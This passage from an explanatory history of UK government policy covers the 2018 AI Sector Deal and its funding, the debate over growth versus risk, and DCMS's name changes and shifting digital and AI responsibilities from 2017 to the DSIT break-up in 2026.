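Ministers put the package at up to £950 million, counting contributions from government, industry and universities. Of this, £603 million was newly allocated and £342 million, more than a third, came from existing budgets. They also listed £42 million for the Alan Turing Institute that had already appeared in the Digital Strategy. The total excluded £250 million for connected and driverless vehicles.

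Greg Clark, the Business Secretary, and Matt Hancock, by then Culture Secretary, both signed the deal, but they did not publish how their departments split the cost. Judging by the largest AI sums, BEIS paid most of the public share. EPSRC had allocated £300 million to research in data science and AI, and also distributed the £100 million for PhD students. The Industrial Strategy Challenge Fund, another part of the research budget, provided £93 million for robots in extreme environments such as nuclear plants and deep mines. DCMS's contribution is harder to identify. The clearest item is £21 million over four years for Tech Nation, the successor to Tech City UK, but that money was for technology firms in general. DCMS had started the process and shared the credit, but it had little money of its own to contribute.

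The deal led to three new bodies. The Office for Artificial Intelligence, a joint unit of DCMS and BEIS, was responsible for carrying out the deal and the wider Grand Challenge. The AI Council brought in leading figures from industry and universities to advise ministers and oversee the Office's progress. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which was not among Hall and Pesenti's recommendations, would advise on the ethical use of data and AI.

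Both reviewers who had proposed the policy signed the deal's foreword with the two ministers, and Pesenti had by then become vice president of AI at Facebook. According to the UK government's *AI Sector Deal One Year On*, Hall became the government's skills champion for AI, and Tabitha Goldstaub, a technology entrepreneur, chaired the AI Council. This was a sensible way to get expert help, but it meant that people from the industry oversaw a deal made for the industry's benefit.

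### Did growth crowd out risk?

Critics can fairly say that the government supported growth with a review, a negotiating partner and a budget, while ministers only promised to read studies of AI's dangers. In its press release, DCMS used Accenture's forecast but left out the warnings that came with it. Purdy and Daugherty had written about racially biased algorithms and called for a code of ethics. They had also told policy makers that public fears about jobs and inequality were valid, and urged them to identify the workers most likely to lose out and help those workers back into the economy.

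The Commons committee whose definition of AI DCMS borrowed for the Digital Strategy had also recommended a standing commission on AI, based at the Alan Turing Institute, to examine the technology's social, ethical and legal effects. The committee thought it was too soon for general regulation but wanted careful scrutiny to begin at once. The strategy did not adopt the proposal for a commission.

The House of Lords committee on AI, which reported in the same month as the sector deal, gives the critics less support. Its members wanted British AI companies to grow, and they also thought general regulation of AI would be inappropriate at that stage. But they proposed an ethical code for all sectors. One of its five principles was that AI should never have the autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive people, a much wider concern than anything in the deal. Presenting AI as a source of growth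 was therefore close to the consensus of the time, and people disagreed mainly about how much else policy should address.

Ministers could reply that existing law already dealt with the most likely harms. Most of the AI they had in mind ran on personal data, and the GDPR, which took effect a month after the deal, limits fully automated decisions that seriously affect people. In 2017, Silicon UK reported, the ICO had also ruled that an arrangement giving Google's AI company DeepMind access to NHS patient data broke data protection rules. The ruling is good evidence that the law applied in practice to AI projects, even new ones owned by a company as large as Google.

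But the case also shows the limits of the argument. The regulator ruled after DeepMind had received the data, and it ruled on whether the patients' information was lawfully used, not on whether an AI system is safe or accurate. Data protection law is little help when a robot injures someone or a company replaces its call centre staff. It covers privacy reasonably well, discrimination partially, and the "dangerous decisions" that ministers themselves had listed in 2017 only weakly.

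The ethics centre could in principle have filled these gaps. In one part of the deal, ministers tasked it with "ensuring" safe and ethical innovation, but in the foreword they described its job as giving advice. An adviser can find a problem early and recommend a new law, but cannot stop a product or order a company to change it. On jobs, ministers mainly offered training. They promised research into the effects of automation and a National Retraining Scheme, starting with £64 million for digital and construction skills.

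The criticism is therefore fair, with some allowance for the date. Data protection law and an advisory body were a defensible start for spam filters and fraud detection. Ministers made a more serious mistake by designing the policy around the products of 2017 while quoting forecasts for 2035. Even the AI Council later wanted a broader approach. In a report that the UK government published in January 2021, the council asked ministers to "double down" on investment, but also to plan for the next 10 to 50 years and to build ethics, security and social impact into the work.

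Later governments kept the economic emphasis. In January 2025 the UK government promised that AI would bring "a decade of national renewal" and accepted all 50 recommendations in a plan by Matt Clifford, a technology investor. Ministers called this a marked change from the previous approach, although they, like their predecessors, had asked someone from the technology industry to recommend ways to make AI grow.

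## The department's name and digital brief, from July 2017 to 2026

DCMS added "Digital" to its name on 3 July 2017, four months after publishing the Digital Strategy. It became the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport but kept its old initials. May and Bradley had agreed the change, according to *UK Media department in Digital rebrand* (Mann, 2017). *DCMS gets new name in digital rebrand* (Johnstone, 2017) quotes Bradley's explanation that half of the department's "policy and delivery work" now covered the digital sectors.

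The Telegraph put the cost of the name change at £3,000, for new stationery and pull-out banners, according to ArtsProfessional's *DCMS changes its name* (2017). The government said it spent a hundred times as much on moving telecoms out of BIS.

### Was half of the work digital?

Bradley counted telecoms, data protection, internet safety, cyber skills and "parts of media and the creative industries" as digital. Ten days later Owen said, more loosely, that half the department's work was on "digital, data and media policy and delivery". Neither gave staff numbers or spending figures to support the claim. Broadcasting had belonged to the department since 1992, so counting it makes the new work look larger than it was.

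The ministers' job descriptions allow a rough check on how much of the department's work was digital. In June 2017 DCMS (2017) listed 29 responsibilities for the four ministers under Bradley. Eleven (38%) were plainly digital, including spectrum, data and online safety. Adding broadcasting, media and the creative industries brings the count to 14 (48%), and Hancock held all 14. "Half" is therefore about right if nearly all of media and the creative industries count as digital, and otherwise too high. The count gives every responsibility equal weight, though telecoms probably occupied more officials than horse racing.

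DCMS was still mainly a culture department when measured by budget or by headcount across all its bodies. The core department employed 640 people, so half would be about 320. Its 45 arm's-length bodies employed more than 30,000, and although these bodies included Ofcom and the ICO, most were museums and organisations for the arts, heritage and sport. Most of the department's spending also went through the arm's-length bodies, above all the BBC. Bradley's claim of half covered only policy and delivery work, so these figures don't contradict it.

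The new name gave neither the department nor Bradley any new powers. At most, the government needed a transfer of functions order to update her title.

### The freedom of information case

On the day of the announcement, a member of the public asked DCMS and the Cabinet Office for the papers behind it. Both refused, and the dispute lasted nearly three years. It produced the best public account of how the government chose the name.

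Officials began emailing each other about the name shortly after polls closed in the general election of 8 June 2017, according to the First-tier Tribunal (2018), which hears freedom of information appeals. The Conservatives had unexpectedly lost their majority, and officials were preparing for a reshuffle before they knew who would govern. Owen told the tribunal that the department would benefit from keeping its identity as DCMS but also needed to recognise its growing digital work, which explains why it added "Digital" to its name but kept the same abbreviation.

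Lord Butler, a former Cabinet Secretary who gave evidence for the government, said lawyers had to make sure the route to the new name could withstand "possible Parliamentary challenge". The tribunal did not record what sort of challenge the lawyers feared. One possibility is a vote to annul an order on the minister's title, which a government without a majority could lose.

The two departments relied mainly on exemptions that protect policy-making and candid advice. In May 2018 the Information Commissioner rejected most of their case in two decisions, the ICO's *Department for Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS)* (2018) and the ICO's *Cabinet Office* (2018), and let them withhold only legal advice. The Commissioner thought some of the exchanges were so trivial that releasing them would hardly make officials less frank. DCMS was the ICO's sponsoring department.

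Both departments appealed. Butler argued that all advice to ministers deserved about as much protection as legal advice. In November 2018 the tribunal ordered the departments to release five partly redacted emails and a note about the name, because these helped to answer the question "Why is the government doing this?" It let them withhold the rest, mostly hurried messages whose release might lead officials to use the phone instead.

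They appealed again, but only over the note; nobody challenged the order to release the five emails. The note included "a potentially controversial idea that was not pursued", according to the Upper Tribunal's *Cabinet Office and Department for Digital Culture Media and Sport* (2020). Owen had said in closed evidence that a specific harm would follow if people learned that DCMS had considered the idea. Judge Kate Markus ruled in April 2020 that the lower tribunal had not explained how it weighed this harm, and might have forgotten the note, so another tribunal would have to reconsider it.

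Neither the emails nor any later ruling on the note seems to be public. Markus contrasted the abandoned idea with "the name change that was eventually adopted", so the idea may have been a different name, perhaps one that dropped an existing subject, but this is a guess. The press release is still the fullest official explanation of the choice of name.

### Does the name matter?

The First-tier Tribunal thought a department's name was "not a matter of any substance" so long as it was not "Orwellian", and quoted Shakespeare's line about a rose by any other name. The Cabinet Office's barrister had argued much the same, but accepted that the name could matter to the department's stakeholders.

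In June 2017 responsibility for arts and culture passed from Hancock to John Glen, a more junior minister. The Creative Industries Federation told ArtsProfessional that the new titles and job descriptions "send a wrong signal" about the importance of the arts and creative industries. DCMS replied that its traditional core was "as important as ever".

Governments also choose names as signals. In 2026 ministers renamed the business department the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (DBIST) "to signify our global leadership in science and innovation". Computer Weekly's *Digital downgrade*, which attacked that year's reorganisation, noted that the new name left out technology and said these were "not superficial decisions".

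The tribunal was deciding only how much the public would gain from reading the emails, but it was also mostly right on the wider question. Although a department's name can show companies and officials what a prime minister cares about, adding "Digital" gave DCMS no authority over other departments and did not stop later prime ministers from taking digital work away from it.

### Data policy and the loss of the brief, 2018 to 2023

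At first the department's brief kept growing. In April 2018 May moved policy on the government's own data, including open data and data sharing between public bodies, from GDS to DCMS. This filled one of the gaps in the department's remit, but it separated the people who made the rules on public data from those who built public services. In an evidence session published by UK Parliament, MPs told Kevin Cunnington, the head of GDS, that they had received "quite a lot of evidence", written and oral, criticising the move. The think tank Policy Exchange wanted DCMS to take over GDS as well, according to IT Pro's *Give DCMS responsibility for GDS, urges think tank*.

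Boris Johnson reversed the transfer after 27 months. On 22 July 2020, he told Parliament that responsibility for government use of data had moved to the Cabinet Office, to help ministers make policy and deliver services (Johnson, 2020, *Machinery of Government*). DCMS kept data policy "for the economy and society". This was close to the arrangement before 2018 and a sensible division, because a culture department had little control over how the tax authority or the health service used their records.

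DCMS lost much more in February 2023. Rishi Sunak created DSIT from parts of BEIS, DCMS and the Cabinet Office, as the National Audit Office's *Departmental Overview 2022-23* (2023) records. Telecoms, digital policy and DCMS's share of AI policy moved to the new department. Michelle Donelan, the Culture Secretary, moved with them, and Lucy Frazer took over DCMS, which no longer had "Digital" in its name. Dods Political Intelligence's *Bye bye BEIS hello DESNZ DSIT and DBT* (2024) described the remaining department as "refocused".

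Sponsorship of the ICO moved to DSIT soon afterwards. Cameron had given no reason for moving the regulator to DCMS in 2015, but Sunak said in a statement quoted by UKAuthority that the new change would support an "innovative and effective approach to the use of personal data", including in AI policy and regulation.

Keir Starmer's Labour government enlarged DSIT in July 2024 by moving GDS there from the Cabinet Office, along with the Central Digital and Data Office and the Incubator for AI (i.AI), a team that builds AI tools for public services. GDS later absorbed i.AI. Because of that merger, DCMS would acquire some of the government's AI specialists in 2026 without taking charge of AI strategy.

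### The return of "Digital" in July 2026

Andy Burnham announced the end of DSIT on 21 July 2026, his first full day as prime minister, according to Global Government Forum's *New UK prime minister unveils plan to ‘rewire government’ on first day* (2026). DCMS got "Digital" back, and Lisa Nandy stayed as its Secretary of State. Burnham is the first former Culture Secretary to become prime minister, according to Creative UK's *What Andy Burnham’s First Cabinet Means for the Cultural and Creative Industries*. City AM's *‘Phenomenal waste of time’* reported that the idea of breaking up DSIT had apparently begun inside the Cabinet Office before Burnham's team approved it.

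The next day, the Cabinet Office outlined the new arrangement in a fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). Ball's *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (2026) and City AM added some of the details.

| Department | What it received in July 2026 |
|---|---|
| DCMS | Telecoms and broadband; online safety and disinformation; GDS, including i.AI; digital inclusion and skills; digital identity policy; sole oversight of Ofcom, which it had shared with DSIT; sponsorship of the data protection regulator |
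| Cabinet Office | AI strategy; AI adoption in the public sector; the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced AI models for serious risks |
| DBIST | Science and research funding; emerging technologies; AI adoption by business; the Sovereign AI Fund |

Burnham also created an Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, which joins Downing Street to the core of the Cabinet Office, and gave it a new AI Taskforce. Kanishka Narayan became AI minister, a joint post in the Cabinet Office and DBIST, with the right to attend cabinet.

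Digital identity policy had moved between departments twice in a year. In October 2025, Starmer gave it to the Cabinet Office and left DSIT to build the system (UK Parliament, *Machinery of Government*, 2025). By the time it reached DCMS, Burnham had scrapped the national digital ID scheme that had been its main purpose.

AI appears twice on the chart of senior posts that DCMS (2026) gave MPs in September. One entry is the Government Chief AI Officer, whose post is part of GDS and moved with it. The other is a team for "Creative Industries and AI" on the culture side of the department, which probably works on copyright, since AI companies want to train their models on books, music and films. Neither entry makes DCMS responsible for AI strategy, but they do create an overlap, because the Cabinet Office leads on AI adoption in the public sector while many of the specialists who would carry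 it out work for Nandy.

### Reasons and objections

Ministers argued that technology was no longer a separate sector and that each part of government should have the digital work closest to its purpose. For DCMS, the main reason given in the fact sheet was that the boundaries between print, broadcasting and social media had "dissolved". Responsibility for AI moved to the centre of government to create a single strategy. In the House of Lords, a minister called this "the elevation of AI", Computer Weekly reported.

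There is a good case for putting media and online safety in one department, because Ofcom now regulates online platforms as well as media, and one department can oversee it more easily than two. *Burnham's Opportunity to Rethink Information Resilience*, published by the defence and security think tank RUSI, also describes a chance to improve the country's response to information threats.

The case for sending GDS to DCMS is much weaker. Ministers cited the "inseparable nature of culture and technology", but that has little relevance to services such as tax returns and driving licences. Ball argued that GDS had owed its early success to the Cabinet Office's power to push reluctant departments, and called DCMS "traditionally a minnow". Heloise Dunlop of the Institute for Government accepted only part of this history, noting in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*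 that GDS had struggled to change other departments even from the Cabinet Office. If so, being at the centre of government isn't enough by itself, which also gives the government less reason to be hopeful about AI adoption.

Dunlop mainly objected to breaking up DSIT at all. DSIT could consider AI alongside the government's digital services and the country's infrastructure, whereas Narayan now answers to two departments, neither of which runs GDS. Reorganisations can cost hundreds of millions of pounds, and DSIT had only just recovered from the last one. Dunlop would have given DSIT more political backing instead. In *Burnham is right to create an Office of the Prime Minister*, her colleague Alex Thomas welcomed the other half of Burnham's plan, a stronger centre, as long overdue.

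DSIT had real faults. Ball quoted Gavin Freeguard, a former programme director at the same institute, who listed low morale, constant restructuring and slow progress on policy. But breaking up a department is itself a restructuring, so it is a strange way to fix the second of these problems.

Dunlop described most of the changes as a return to the position before DSIT. This is true of telecoms, online safety and science, but not of GDS and AI strategy, the two subjects that matter most for digital government. In 2026 DCMS got GDS, which had never belonged to it, although City AM wrote that GDS "returns" there. DCMS did not get AI strategy, which it had shared with the business department before 2023.

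### From the announcement to December 2026

As in December 2010, the announcement came before the details. ISPreview's *Government Responsibility for UK Broadband and Mobile Returns to DCMS* (2026) described several days of conflicting reports about whether telecoms would go to DCMS or DBIST, until the fact sheet settled the question. Two weeks later, ministers still had not published their portfolios or confirmed where each DSIT team would go.

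Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to all three departments with questions. Markson (2026) reported in *Committee chair seeks answers on DSIT breakup* that she saw merit in spreading technology policy across government but feared that important issues would get less priority. She had also written to DSIT on 15 July, days before its abolition, about research funding and other matters. Two Secretaries of State, Nandy and Reynolds (2026), replied jointly on 9 September because the subjects now belonged to both DCMS and DBIST.

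The September chart, marked "interim", listed separate chief operating officer posts for the former DCMS and the former DSIT, so the two organisations had not yet fully merged. The former DSIT post was vacant.

By December the restored name was in ordinary use. DCMS issued *UK creative businesses to benefit from funding package* (2026) under that name on 25 November, and the Commons committee that scrutinises the department had also adopted it. On 12 November an MP asked Nandy for a statement on her responsibilities, and she spoke about wheelchair rugby league and abuse in the entertainment industry, according to Hansard's *Topical Questions* (2026). Ministers use these statements for the news of the week, so her choice of topics is weak evidence of her priorities.

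On 13 October 2026, committee chair Caroline Dinenage wrote to the creative industries minister, Ian Murray, that it "remains unclear" which minister and department were in charge of AI and copyright (House of Commons, *AI and copyright*, 2026). She asked for an answer by 30 October, and for a new date for the consultation on AI imitations of artists' voices and faces, which the government had planned for the summer.
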